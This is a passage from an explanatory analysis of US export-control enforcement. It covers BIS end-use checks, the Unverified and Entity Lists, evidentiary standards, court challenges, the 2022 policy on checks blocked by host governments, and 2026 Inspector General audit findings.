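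The officer recommends an unverified rating, the supervisor agrees, and a specialist nominates the distributor for the Unverified List. Section 744.15 sets no minimum share of servers that a firm must account for, so 60 out of 100 is neither an automatic pass nor an automatic failure. BIS could accept a plausible story from a cooperative firm, or it could list a firm over five missing servers. Here it lists the distributor in April 2026. The entry looks the same as it would if the distributor had accounted for no servers, and it affects purchases of everything subject to the EAR, not just servers.

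In May the distributor orders $1,800 worth of power supplies, which need no license. Before shipping them, the manufacturer has to obtain a UVL statement, and it must report the export although the value is below $2,500. The distributor used to keep power supplies in stock, but it now waits for a hospital's order and names the hospital as the end user. It also wants a firewall that used to ship under a license exception, so the manufacturer applies for a license. Another supplier sees the distributor's name in its screening software and closes the account.

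When the distributor signed in May 2026, it agreed to cooperate with checks on transactions going back to May 2021. The 100 servers fall within that period, so BIS can check again on the 40 it could not trace.

Without waiting for that, the distributor goes through bank deposits, warranty registrations and old messages, and identifies the buyers of 36 servers. It learns that the other four were scrapped after a flood and finds the insurance claim. It sends all this to the Office of Enforcement Analysis with a request for removal. The file gives an officer addresses to visit, but does not clear the distributor by itself. The officer inspects a sample of the servers, matches the serial numbers and reads the insurance papers. The supervisor rates the new check favorable, and the Deputy Assistant Secretary approves the removal. When BIS publishes the removal, sellers can use license exceptions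 again and no longer need UVL statements from the distributor.

The outcome would be less certain if the distributor could trace only 30 of the 40 servers. BIS has to judge whether the company is legitimate and reliable, which is a different question from whether every server has been found. It might remove a distributor that now records every buyer from the list despite the 10 missing servers, or it might decide that 10 are too many.

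Suppose instead that the bank records led to a buyer who had sent 10 servers to a prohibited military user. As at the first visit, admitting this could hurt the distributor more than staying unverified would. But each UVL statement it signs while it stays unverified commits it to give full and accurate information about those servers if an officer asks.

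## The Entity List and how much proof each listing needs

BIS can put the distributor with the 40 missing servers on the Unverified List without believing it did anything wrong. To put the same distributor on the Entity List, the US government must have facts to support what it believes about the distributor. To fine or convict it, the government has to prove a violation.

### From doubt to belief to proof

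Section 744.11(b) of the EAR sets the test for adding a party to the Entity List. The version that the Bureau of Industry and Security published in October 2022 requires "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party is or has been involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy.

The facts normally concern the party itself. A waybill showing that the servers left for a prohibited military user would count, but a general impression that distributors in the region keep bad records would not. The facts have to make the belief reasonable, which takes much less proof than certainty. Because a significant risk is enough, a company can meet the test before it has done any harm.

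The section gives examples of such activities, including support for terrorism and some dealings in conventional weapons. The loosest example is conduct that poses a risk of violating the EAR, when officials think reviewing the company's purchases in advance would help prevent violations. A company can therefore meet the test without breaking any export rule.

A company that merely cannot account for its goods usually does not meet the test for the Entity List. When the Bureau of Industry and Security separated the Unverified List from the Entity List in 2013, it said that it might not be able to use the Entity List, particularly when the company had done nothing to cause the end-use check to fail.

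A penalty requires proof that someone broke the rules. In a criminal case, prosecutors have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. For a civil penalty, BIS has to bring charges that the company can contest, but it does not always have to prove knowledge or intent. In a rule in the Federal Register (2025), BIS warned exporters that it can hold them strictly liable for unauthorized exports, even if they did not know who really owned the buyer.

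Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's survey, describes three recent cases that ended in penalties:

- Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty and faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures. It had sold to an alias of a Chinese military university on the Entity List.
- Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment that it supplied from South Korea without licenses, after a customer went on the Entity List.
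- Bosch received a civil penalty of about $36 million over sensors and software made in Germany for Huawei or its affiliates.

In each case the seller paid the penalty, and the government had already put the buyer or a related company on the Entity List. A listing based on reasonable cause makes later penalties easier to obtain, because the government has to prove that a seller supplied a listed buyer without a required license, but not that the buyer did what the listing alleged.

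### When a refusal is enough

The US government can add a company to the Entity List for obstructing an end-use check by keeping officials out, withholding information or lying, even if it has no evidence that the company diverted goods.

Under the 2022 text, delay and evasion count as obstruction, even without an open refusal, if they prevent the check or make its results inaccurate or useless. But the company's conduct must have a "nexus", or connection, to the failure of the check. The connection is clear if a manager cancels three appointments and then sends the officer to the wrong warehouse. A company has not obstructed the check if the officer finds the right warehouse and the manager honestly does not know where the goods went.

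Under a duty to explain, placement on the Entity List is the penalty for silence. It gives a company with something to hide more to lose by stonewalling, but only where BIS can tell evasion from poor record-keeping.

Since 2022, the US has also been able to put a company on the Entity List if the host government keeps refusing to allow checks, even if the company is willing to be checked.

### Who decides

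BIS runs the Unverified List alone, but the interagency End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Department of Commerce chairs the committee, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy are its other regular members, and Treasury joins where appropriate.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, any member department may propose that the committee add, change or remove an entry. The committee votes within 30 days unless all the members agree to postpone. It can add a party by majority vote, but it needs a unanimous vote to remove a party or change its entry. With four departments voting, three can add a company to the list, and any one can block its removal.

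That veto can be overruled. A department that loses a vote can take the matter to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, then to the Export Administration Review Board, and finally to the President. The committee and the board can decide without unanimity. Only a department can escalate a case, so a company that loses by one vote needs another department to do so on its behalf.

The committee uses the opposite voting rule when it approves a "validated end-user", a foreign buyer that can receive certain goods without a separate license for each sale. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, a copy of the rules on a trade-compliance site, the committee must be unanimous to grant approval, but a majority can withdraw it. Disagreement among the departments therefore counts against the company, as it does in Entity List decisions.

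This may be sensible if one diverted shipment could do great damage. It also means a mistaken listing is harder to undo than to make, even if most of the committee recognizes the mistake.

### What each list does to a company's trade

For each company, the committee decides which goods need a license and how BIS will treat applications, so two companies on the Entity List can face different restrictions.

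| | Unverified List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Goods that would otherwise need no license | The seller may ship them after obtaining a UVL statement | The seller needs a license for some or all goods, as the entry specifies |
| License exceptions | Unavailable | Unavailable, apart from narrow cases |
| License applications | Usual policy, probably with closer scrutiny | Policy stated in the entry, often a presumption of denial |
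| Foreign-made goods | Only those already subject to the EAR | For some entries, also further products made with US technology |
| Removal | BIS removes the company once it has verified it | The committee has to agree unanimously, unless a higher body decides |

The distributor's $1,800 order for power supplies needed only a signed statement under the Unverified List. If the distributor were instead on the Entity List, with an entry covering everything subject to the EAR, the supplier would have to apply for a license, and BIS would probably refuse it.

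Some entries have looser rules for particular needs. The entry for Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, carried a presumption of denial for most goods, but BIS would consider case by case goods needed to detect or treat infectious disease. JSC Integral, which is involved with the International Space Station, can receive some goods under a license exception for government uses.

### Subsidiaries of listed companies

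An Entity List entry has traditionally covered the named company and any branch in the same country that was not a separate legal entity. It has not covered a legally separate subsidiary unless BIS listed the subsidiary too. A listed company could therefore set up a new firm to buy on its behalf, and BIS would have to find and list that firm.

BIS tried to close this gap with its Affiliates rule, which took effect on September 29, 2025. The rule, published in the Federal Register, automatically extends the restrictions to any foreign company that is at least 50 percent owned by one or more listed parties. Separate holdings are added together, so a company falls under the rule if one listed party owns 35 percent and another owns 15 percent. Indirect ownership also counts. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply.

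The rule covers companies owned by parties on the Entity List or BIS's Military End-User List, and by certain parties under Treasury Department sanctions. It does not cover companies owned by parties on the Unverified List, because BIS reasoned that such a subsidiary may never have failed a check of its own. It also leaves out companies owned by parties under denial orders, because BIS has another procedure for people and firms related to those parties, which includes notice and a chance to respond.

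None of this currently applies, because BIS suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025. Miller & Chevalier attribute the suspension to trade negotiations between the United States and China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until January 10, 2027. Until then, Entity List restrictions apply to a legally separate subsidiary only if it is itself listed.

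If the rule returns, BIS will need to know only who owns a subsidiary, not what the subsidiary has done. A seller that knows a listed party owns part of its customer, but cannot find out how much, will have to resolve the question, apply for a license or find an applicable exception. A subsidiary that considers itself harmless can ask the committee to exempt it by changing its owner's entry, but the committee must vote unanimously to do so. BIS expected about 30 such requests a year from companies with owners on the Entity List.

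### What a failed explanation proves

The likelihood that a company has diverted goods it cannot account for depends on how common diversion is among the companies BIS checks, and on how often honest companies also cannot account for theirs. The percentages in the following example are invented.

Suppose BIS checks 2,000 companies and 5 percent of them, or 100, have diverted goods. Of these diverters, 80 percent cannot account for the goods, while the rest have forged papers good enough to satisfy the officer. Of the 1,900 honest companies, 10 percent also fail, because they lost invoices or never recorded who bought what. The failures then consist of 80 diverters and 190 honest companies, so about 30 percent of the companies that fail are diverters:

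(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.040 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30

The failed check is evidence of diversion because it raises the probability from 5 percent to about 30 percent, but about 70 percent of the companies that failed are honest. An official who knows that 80 percent of diverters fail could easily but wrongly assume that 80 percent of the companies that fail are diverters.

Now suppose the host government blocks every check. All 2,000 companies go unverified, including the 100 diverters. The probability that an unverified company is a diverter stays at 5 percent because honest companies and diverters are equally likely to go unverified. It would rise only if the government blocked checks on diverters more often than checks on honest companies.

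The result depends heavily on how well honest companies keep records. If 30 percent of honest companies failed instead of 10 percent, only about 12 percent of all the companies that failed would be diverters. If 2 percent of honest companies failed, about 68 percent would be. Clear record-keeping rules therefore make a failed explanation more informative, provided that companies know the rules before anyone asks for the records.

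Refusing a check or lying to the officer may be stronger evidence of diversion than lacking records, because an honest company has less reason to do it. If 30 of 100 diverters (30 percent) but only 19 of 1,900 honest companies (1 percent) refused or lied, about 61 percent of the companies that did so would be diverters. This supports BIS's practice of using the stricter Entity List for obstruction, although some honest companies may refuse because they fear exposing trade secrets or breaking their own country's laws.

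What BIS may reasonably do at each probability also depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that a company is a diverter, H the harm that a restriction would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the restriction to an honest company. If the two can be measured on the same scale, the restriction does more good than harm on average when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

At 30 percent, the harm has to be about 2.4 times the cost. Asking for a signed statement and reviewing some sales in advance could easily pass that test for a buyer of missile parts, even counting the suppliers a listed company loses. A presumption of denial on everything the company buys from America is harder to justify. It might be reasonable for a buyer of very dangerous goods, but it could destroy an honest distributor of ordinary office servers to prevent a fairly small harm.

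A 30 percent probability of diversion is too low to support a penalty for it, because it falls below even the "more likely than not" standard of an ordinary civil lawsuit and far below the standard for a criminal conviction.

At 5 percent, the harm must be 19 times the cost. More importantly, the blocked check gives BIS no reason to treat this company differently from any other company in the example. A restriction might still be justified because the goods are too dangerous to sell where nobody can inspect them, but that reason would apply to every buyer in the country.

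Section 744.11 does not assign percentages to "reasonable cause" or "significant risk." A 30 percent chance of diversion is arguably a significant risk, so that probability alone would not keep a company with missing records off the Entity List. The company's only protection may be the requirement for specific facts about its involvement or the risk it poses.

### Hearings, reasons and courts

If many companies that fail a check are honest, they need a good way to correct mistakes. The main objection to the Entity List is that it gives them little opportunity to do so. The committee's procedures don't give a company notice of a proposed listing or a chance to respond before the vote. The published reasons may be a sentence or two covering several companies.

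A company may struggle to learn more even after it is listed. Husch Blackwell, a law firm representing the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the proposal behind YMTC's listing. The firm also sent ten requests to the committee's member departments, according to its complaint (Husch Blackwell, 2024). In October 2025, more than two years after the firm made its requests, a federal judge ruled that BIS had not adequately justified withholding the documents, according to the trade publication WorldECR (2025).

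BIS can also restrict a company without publishing its name. Under the same reasonable-cause test, it may tell an individual seller that sales to a particular buyer need a license. It can give this notice orally at first, with written notice following within two working days. The rule does not provide for notice to the buyer.

A listed company also has little recourse in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rules out most ordinary judicial review of the evidence and the agency's reasoning. The Changji Esquel case tested the limited review that remained.

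Changji operates a spinning mill in Xinjiang, and its case did not involve an end-use check. In July 2020 the Commerce Department put Changji and ten other Chinese companies on the Entity List, stating that Changji used forced labor by members of Muslim minorities. Changji denied this, pointed to clean audits and sued a year later. It argued that the 2018 Act did not allow BIS to list companies over human rights, and that BIS had not produced the "specific and articulable facts" its own rules required.

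In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2021), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to order BIS to suspend the company's listing while the case continued. He noted that the EAR do not specifically require BIS to disclose to the company the facts supporting its listing. During the case, the End-User Review Committee had decided to remove Changji on certain conditions, but the company was still on the list three months later.

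In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the refusal, comparing this kind of lawsuit to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. Because of the exemption in the 2018 Act, the court could ask only whether BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. It found no such prohibition on listing companies for human rights abuses. It also declined to examine whether the facts supported the listing, because doing so would largely recreate the review that Congress had ruled out.

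The court ruled only on Changji's request for a temporary order. It did not find that Changji used forced labor or give final judgment in the case. It also did not decide whether the Constitution entitled the company to a hearing, a claim Changji made in its lawsuit but did not rely on when asking for the order.

Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, argues that BIS has stretched the meaning of "national security" without clear justification. Moloney starts from a Supreme Court decision that ended judicial deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. That decision may not help listed companies much, because the limited review in *Changji Esquel* was already more favorable to the government than the deference the Court ended.

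The Constitution may offer a better route. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit considered a different list under a different statute, the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Listed companies cannot receive certain government contracts. Hesai makes laser sensors for cars. The court held that the Pentagon should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making a final decision. The Pentagon argued that a warning would help companies hide their ownership, but it had not explained why that was likely in Hesai's case.

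One precedent behind the *Hesai* decision involved a restriction much like an export restriction. A police chief had posted notices in liquor stores forbidding them to sell to a named woman, and in 1971 the Supreme Court held that she was entitled to notice and a hearing before they went up. The Entity List similarly restricts other people's sales to a named buyer. But a foreign company with no presence in the United States may have no constitutional rights to assert, and the government could argue that no foreigner has a right to buy American exports.

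Companies on the Pentagon's list can also ask a court to examine the evidence. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit rejected a drone maker's claim to advance notice because the company had not shown that the listing largely shut it out of its business. The court still reviewed the findings against DJI. It accepted that DJI received Chinese government assistance, but disagreed with the lower court that the unclassified record supported the finding that DJI contributed to China's defense industry. The court in *Changji Esquel* would not conduct that kind of review.

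### The case for acting before proof

The government's best reply to these objections is that a listing is preventive. It does not fine anyone, and it mainly controls future sales. If BIS had to wait for proof of diversion, the goods might be gone before it could act. Advance notice could also let a company stock up on American goods before the restriction took effect. A temporary hold on shipments while the company prepared its answer would reduce that risk, but it would also delay shipments to companies that turned out to be harmless.

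Listed companies can also ask to be removed, a right the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) wrote explicitly into the EAR. The bureau says the committee reviews the whole Entity List every year. The committee may remove a company that has stopped the activity behind its listing and is unlikely to resume it, or that no longer poses a significant risk.

Removals have been rare recently. By Miller & Chevalier's count, BIS added 143 parties to the Entity List in March, September and October 2025 and removed one in November. It made no additions or removals in the first half of 2026. These figures give a listed company little reason to expect a quick removal, though they do not show how many companies deserved removal or asked for it.

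The preventive argument is therefore more convincing for the Unverified List than for the Entity List, which may cut a company off from nearly all its American supplies. Under section 744.11, BIS "may" remove a company that stops whatever caused its listing, but does not have to.

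## When a government prevents the check

A company can have its machines in place and its invoices in order and still fail an end-use check, because an export control officer cannot visit without the host government's cooperation. This is the hardest case for a duty to explain. The company may be willing to answer, but its government prevents the check, and BIS has to decide whether to restrict the company anyway.

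### Checks in China

In China, BIS relies on the Ministry of Commerce to arrange visits. The law firm ArentFox Schiff wrote in *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (October 2022) that many companies in China already knew the ministry's role in checks from experience. In *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, the law firm Hughes Hubbard mentioned reports that the Chinese government persistently refused to schedule checks in time.

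US officials have given different accounts of how bad the problem was. Kevin Kurland, a senior enforcement official at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a Senate subcommittee that before October 2022 China "had not allowed us to conduct a check in over two years", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). In August 2023, BIS had described lengthy scheduling delays in the same period.

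BIS's listings fit the milder account better. On October 7, 2022, BIS removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List because it had verified them. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* that seven of the nine had been on the list only since February. Since BIS normally verifies a listed company by completing a check, some checks in China had probably gone ahead that year.

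China's reasons are harder to establish than its conduct. In October 2022 Beijing publicly condemned BIS's new chip controls as "bullying", according to Pan in the *South China Morning Post*. When BIS later removed a group of Chinese companies from the list, the state newspaper China Daily reported that Chinese experts welcomed the move, and emphasized mutual respect and communication. Neither statement explains why the ministry delayed a particular visit.

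A government could refuse a check for reasons unrelated to the company. If it lets an American official inspect a factory under American regulations, it comes close to conceding that those regulations apply on its territory. It could also be hiding a diversion that it ordered itself, and BIS cannot tell from an unanswered letter which reason applies.

### Two 60-day deadlines

On October 7, 2022, Matthew Axelrod, then BIS's top enforcement official, issued a memorandum called "Addressing Foreign Government Prevention of End-Use Checks". It set out a policy with two steps:

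1. If a host government's inaction has prevented a check for 60 days after BIS requested it, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List.
2. If the government is still preventing the check 60 days after the company went on that list, BIS starts the process of adding it to the Entity List.

For companies already on the Unverified List, BIS counted the second period from the date of the memorandum, so their deadline was December 6, 2022.

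BIS cannot move a company to the Entity List on its own at the second deadline, because the End-User Review Committee still has to vote. In 2023 BIS described this second step as initiating the interagency process, although some summaries of the policy state that the company "will be" moved.

Suppose BIS asks a foreign ministry on March 1 to arrange a visit to a small lens maker, and the ministry does not reply. BIS can begin the process of adding the company to the Unverified List on April 30. If the company is listed on May 10, BIS can propose it for the Entity List on July 9, and the committee would normally vote by August 8. In a little over five months, the company could go from having no restrictions to needing a license for everything it buys from the United States. It might not have known about the request at first, since BIS sometimes notifies only the government.

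Axelrod allowed extensions, but only in "rare" cases. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List; Sets New 60-Day Clock*, BIS may extend a deadline if extenuating circumstances justify the foreign government's failure to get the check done. Because extensions depend on the government's reasons, a lens maker that had written to its ministry every week would have no better claim to one than a lens maker that had done nothing.

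### A risk outside the company's control

BIS also had to change the EAR, because the Entity List was for parties involved in harmful activities or likely to become involved in them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List; Clarifications to Activities and Criteria* (2022) added that a party may pose a significant risk through circumstances "outside of its own control". Its one example is a host government's sustained lack of cooperation, which prevents BIS from determining whether the party complies with the EAR.

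BIS called this a clarification, but Akin Gump considered it new because the EAR had never explicitly linked a host government's lack of cooperation to the Entity List.

The amendment requires only that the lack of cooperation be "sustained" and that the committee believe reviewing sales in advance would help BIS prevent violations. It does not mention 60 days. The specific example covers companies already on the Unverified List, so a company should normally have some warning before the heavier restrictions. But because the deadlines are in a memorandum, BIS could shorten or drop them without amending the regulations.

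BIS justified the change by arguing that, because it uses checks to reduce the risk of diversion, a government that deliberately keeps preventing them acts against US interests. A company that cannot get a check may then be at significant risk of involvement in activities against those interests, which gives BIS grounds to list it.

The middle step is the weak one because the government is obstructing the check, and the company's only connection to that government may be its address. If the government refuses checks on every company in the country, its refusal is not evidence against any particular company.

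### What BIS did next

BIS recorded the main changes of the following 14 months in notices, including *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (Federal Register, 2022).

| Date | Changes BIS made to the Unverified List | Companies it moved to the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | Added 31 Chinese parties and removed nine it had verified | None |
| December 16, 2022 | Removed 26 Chinese parties and one Pakistani party it had verified | Nine Russian parties, because of blocked checks; Yangtze Memory, because of a risk of diversion |
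| August 22, 2023 | Removed 27 Chinese parties and six others it had verified | None |
| December 2023 | Added 13 Chinese parties and removed four it had verified | None |

Most of the 31 Chinese parties that BIS added to the Unverified List in October 2022 came off within a year. BIS verified 11 of them by mid-December and another 11 by the following August. It removed one more, a laser company in Ningbo, in a December 2023 rule. BIS moved Yangtze Memory to the Entity List. The other seven do not appear among the removals on those dates.

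The committee applied the policy as written to nine Russian parties, including a branch of a state port company, a microelectronics firm and a business security academy. The Federal Register notice gives the same ground for all nine, that the Russian government had prevented a check for 60 days or more, and does not accuse any of them of diverting goods. The committee imposed a license requirement on everything subject to the EAR, with a policy of denial.

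The listings do not seem to have gotten BIS any access in Russia. Kurland testified that within a year BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. By then the United States was refusing most sensitive exports to Russia because of the war in Ukraine, so the Russian government had little American trade left to save by admitting inspectors.

In August 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security took two more Russian parties off the Unverified List. The committee had already put both on the Entity List in June 2022, four months before the memorandum, so they were not listed there under the new policy.

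### Yangtze Memory and Shanghai Micro Electronics

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is China's largest maker of memory chips. BIS put it on the Unverified List on October 7, 2022, and the committee put it on the Entity List on December 16, ten days after the deadline for companies already on the Unverified List. The timing alone does not show that the policy led to YMTC's placement on the Entity List.

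The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave a different official reason for listing YMTC. Its *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022) cited information that YMTC might divert goods to companies already on the Entity List, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision, and expressly stated that the listing was unrelated to the prevention of an end-use check. Members of Congress had also been urging BIS for months to add YMTC to the list, so the company might well have been listed without the October policy.

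BIS did not say whether it ever checked YMTC. Ten days before the listing, Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, declined to say whether officials had been able to check any particular company.

On December 16, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment from the Unverified List because it had verified the company's bona fides. The same day, the committee put the company on the Entity List for acquiring, or trying to acquire, American goods in support of China's military modernization. For that reason, BIS's press release *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) counted a net 25 Chinese removals, although the notice named 26.

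The two decisions can both be right. An officer may find that a company is genuine and can account for a shipment, while other evidence connects the company to the military. BIS also warns in its notices that verification does not prevent a later Entity List decision. Even so, the policy depends on companies having some confidence that passing a check will improve their position, so that they press their governments to allow one. The case weakens that confidence, because Shanghai Micro Electronics was added to the Entity List on the same day it was removed from the Unverified List.

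### Did pressure on companies produce access?

In the December 2022 BIS press release, Axelrod said the policy was "yielding results", and in 2023 BIS said it had led directly to checks being scheduled in China.

The timing supports this. By December 16, ten weeks after the memorandum, BIS had verified 26 Chinese parties. On December 6, Estevez said that the Chinese ministry had become more forthcoming, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China, Expects No Big Changes* (2022). Kurland said that BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the policy's first year.

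Pan reported in November 2022, citing people briefed on the matter, that listed Chinese entities were contacting US officials to seek checks. This shows that the companies felt the pressure, but not whether they persuaded the ministry to cooperate or the ministry had already decided to.

Independent figures are consistent with this. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted the post-shipment verifications BIS selected for China and Hong Kong together. There were 84 in both fiscal 2020 and 2021, and 62 in 2022. The number rose to 238 in fiscal 2023, which began six days before the memorandum, and fell to 174 in 2024.

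These figures are an imperfect measure of Chinese cooperation. They include Hong Kong, leave out pre-license checks, and count the verifications BIS selected rather than those it completed. Part of the jump may have come from BIS asking more often because it expected a better answer. But the jump does not simply reflect more checks everywhere, because the worldwide number cannot have risen nearly fourfold. BIS completed 2,988 checks worldwide in fiscal 2022 and 2023 combined, and described a total of just over 1,500 in 2023 as its highest ever for one year.

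Several other things may have helped:

- **Earlier cooperation.** The nine removals on October 7 suggest that access had begun to improve before BIS announced the policy.
- **The end of pandemic restrictions.** China dropped quarantine for foreign arrivals on January 8, 2023, which would have made later visits easier. It cannot explain the checks that BIS had completed by mid-December.
- **Diplomacy.** BIS announced the 27 Chinese removals of August 2023 one day before China's commerce ministry announced a visit by the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. The visit may have influenced when BIS published the removals, but BIS had to complete the checks first.

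The removals also overstate the improvement. BIS removed 53 Chinese parties in December 2022 and August 2023, but it had added 22 of them on the day of the memorandum. An agency that adds names and then checks them will produce removals even if nothing else changes. The other 31 removals are better evidence because those parties had been on the list longer.

The policy probably did speed up access, and the checks of late 2022 are the best evidence for that. It is less certain how long the effect lasted. Estevez noted at the time that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had seen China change its attitude like this before. In December 2023, BIS added 13 more Chinese parties that it could not verify to the Unverified List, although the summary of the rule does not attribute any of these cases to the Chinese government.

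China also gave up fairly little by allowing these visits. Even the 238 verifications selected in fiscal 2023 covered only about one in every 8,000 exports to China and Hong Kong.

### Whether the policy still stands

The policy appears to remain in force in late 2026. BIS still lists the memorandum on its *Enforcement Policy Memoranda* page, and under the version of section 744.15 in force in August 2026, a government's lack of cooperation is still a reason for an unverified listing. Miller & Chevalier lists the withdrawal of one rule on AI chips and the suspension of the Affiliates rule among the notable changes from the start of 2025 to June 2026, but no change to the policy on blocked checks.

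It is less clear whether BIS keeps to the deadlines. The 12 Chinese entries from June 2014 that were still on the Unverified List in April 2025 had been there for more than eight years when the second clock started. If the Chinese government was blocking those checks, BIS should have proposed the companies for the Entity List in December 2022. An outsider cannot tell whether BIS had listed them for another reason, such as an empty address, proposed them and had the committee decline, or let the deadline pass.

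BIS was also poorly equipped to track a 60-day deadline. The Inspector General found that 99 of the 642 verifications selected for China and Hong Kong from fiscal 2020 to 2024 had stayed open for months or years, and that nobody had carried out 23 of them. BIS managers learned of this from the auditors. The case system cannot alert officials to an overdue check, so they have to look through the files one at a time. The auditors blamed poor oversight within BIS, not Chinese obstruction. A company should not lose trade because of such a delay, but it would have trouble finding out whether BIS or its own government had caused it.

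### Should a company answer for its government?

The argument for the policy is that if BIS cannot find out where a machine went, the danger is the same whether the owner or a ministry kept the officer out. On this view, BIS does not need to show fault, because a listing is meant to be preventive. Wilson Sonsini, in *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy; Adds YMTC, 30 Additional Chinese Entities* (2022), noted that the restrictions escalate whether the company or its government prevented the check.

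An exemption for willing companies would also be open to abuse. A government could protect any company by refusing the visit, while the company said it was willing to cooperate. A government may most want to protect the companies with the most to hide, particularly if they supply its military.

Finally, BIS has few other ways to apply pressure. It cannot compel a foreign ministry to answer, but it can affect companies the ministry cares about. The Chinese removals suggest that this sometimes works, and most of the companies involved resumed normal trade within a year.

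The first objection to the policy is that a company doesn't control whether its government allows the check. Yangtze Memory, which Wilson Sonsini described as state-owned, may be able to get a minister's attention, but a lens maker in Foshan probably can't. The policy treats them alike, although the threat can only change the behavior of a company with some influence over its government.

The burden also falls unevenly. BIS selects very few shipments for a check, so two lens makers may buy the same American equipment, and only the one whose name BIS sent to the ministry will face the deadlines. If the problem is that nobody can inspect goods in that country, a license requirement for the whole country would be more consistent. But it would cost American exporters far more, which may be why BIS prefers to act against individual companies.

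The company also may not know what it has to fix. Akin Gump complained that BIS did not say which of the 31 parties it had listed because their government had prevented a check, so a company could not tell whether the second 60-day period applied to it. A company that assumed BIS doubted its invoices might spend those 60 days collecting paperwork when it needed to lobby its ministry.

The policy also lets a hostile or indifferent government decide which of its companies suffer. The government could hurry through visits to favored companies and ignore the rest. This would at least make a refusal more informative, since a ministry that allows most checks but keeps blocking those at one company has singled it out. The reason might be diversion, but it might equally be that the owner has fallen out with an official.

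The best answer to these objections is to let a company prove its case another way. BIS already accepts substitutes for its own check, such as a visit by the American exporter, when a company seeks removal from the Unverified List. The October 2022 rule did not change section 744.15, so companies should still have this option.

However, an exporter's report is weaker evidence than an officer's, because the exporter wants to keep selling. The foreign company would have to persuade an exporter to make the trip, and BIS to accept the result, before the second deadline. The company might also anger its own government by helping foreigners get around a refusal. The 2022 rule created no matching route off the Entity List.

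A fairer policy would pause the second clock while a company pursued a substitute check in good faith. BIS could keep the milder Unverified List restrictions in place meanwhile, so a government could not free a company from scrutiny by refusing a visit. BIS would then reserve the Entity List for companies that had turned down a reasonable chance to prove their case, or against which it had other evidence.

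The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also direct more of the pressure at governments themselves. It threatened to do so in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that warns of consequences for countries that tolerate evasion of chip controls. The consequences would then fall closer to whoever decided to prevent the check, though restrictions on a whole country would still affect companies that had no part in that decision.

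## How often a failed check has consequences

A company that fails an end-use check is supposed to face at least closer screening, and it may also be put on a public list or investigated. BIS often did not take these steps. The best evidence comes from two 2026 audits by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, one of checks related to Russia and Belarus and the other of checks in China and Hong Kong.

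### What the auditors examined

The Russia audit, published in May 2026, covered 676 checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023. The auditors reviewed 157 of these: all 38 unfavorable checks, all 94 unverified ones, and 25 favorable ones that they chose by judgment.

The figures on failed checks are therefore complete for this group, but the figures for the whole 157 do not describe a typical check, because 132 of the 157 failed. Supporting records were missing from 71 percent of the 157 files, and that share could be quite different among all 676.

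The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's China audit, published in June 2026, examined whether BIS finished the 642 post-shipment verifications of fiscal 2020 to 2024 on time and followed up on them. It does not report how many received each rating or led to an addition to the Unverified List, so only the Russia audit gives a rate for additions to the list.

### From a failed check to a list

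The Russia audit traced what happened after each of the 94 unverified checks.

| | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified checks | 29 | 65 |
| Party added to the watch list promptly | 4 | 22 |
| Added after 60 to 180 days | 0 | 20 |
| Added after 180 to 365 days | 0 | 10 |
| Added after more than a year | 18 | 5 |
| Not added | 7 | 8 |
| Check led to the Unverified List | 0 | 8 |

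BIS told the auditors that a party should go on the internal watch list within days after a check closes, but adding one party took 706 days. About a third of the parties were missing from the list when the auditors asked about them. Specialists then added 19 but never added the other 15. BIS blamed the heavy workload after the United States expanded its sanctions on Russia and Belarus.

Adding a company to the watch list, even promptly, does little if the company buys goods that need no license, because the list applies only to license applications. BIS has to use a public list to restrict those purchases.

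Only eight of the 94 unverified checks, or about 9 percent, led to a party being added to the Unverified List. Specialists said they should have nominated parties in 19 other cases. If they had, and BIS had listed all of them, the share would have been 29 percent.

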